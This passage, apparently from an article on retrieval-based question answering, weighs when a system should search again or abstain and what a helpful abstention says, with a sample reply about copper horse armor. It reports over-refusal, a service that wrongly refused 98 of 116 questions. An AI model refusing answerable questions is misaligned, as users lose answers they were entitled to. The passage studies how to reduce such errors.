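With $g=0.3$, $h=0.1$ and $k=0.02$, another search is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points. A medical system would have the higher penalty, so it should abstain in cases where a trivia system should search again.

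The chance of success, $g$, depends on what the last search found. In the *Home Alone* example, the first search supplies a name that allows a more precise search. If the system has already searched for the armor value of copper horse armor without finding it, rephrasing the query is more likely to return another near match than the answer. A sensible rule is to continue while each search fills a gap or reveals a more specific one, and to stop when a search aimed at a gap does neither. None of these studies tested that rule.

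### What a useful abstention contains

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user what to do next. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline and then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. Declining first keeps the user from mistaking what follows for an answer.

Gemma's reply about copper horse armor, quoted by Thakur and colleagues, went further. It stated which materials the text did list, so the player could tell that the search had found the right subject and that only copper was missing. An even better reply would give the date of the documents and suggest where to look:

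> I can't find an armor value for copper horse armor. The wiki pages I searched are from March 2025 and cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The item may be newer than these pages, so the current wiki or the game's recent update notes might list it.

The reply neither denies that the item exists nor substitutes the value for gold. The developer has to supply the date, since passages often don't include one. Having the model choose from a fixed list of places to look is also safer, because it can invent sources as well as answers.

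Naming the missing fact also makes a mistaken refusal easier to correct. When unanswerable questions are rare, most refusals may be mistakes, as in the service with 98 wrong refusals out of 116. A user who can open the closest passages may find the answer there, or notice that the system misunderstood the question. If another program reads the reply, the developer can put the missing fact, the documents searched and their date in separate fields, so the program can start a new search without interpreting the wording of the refusal.
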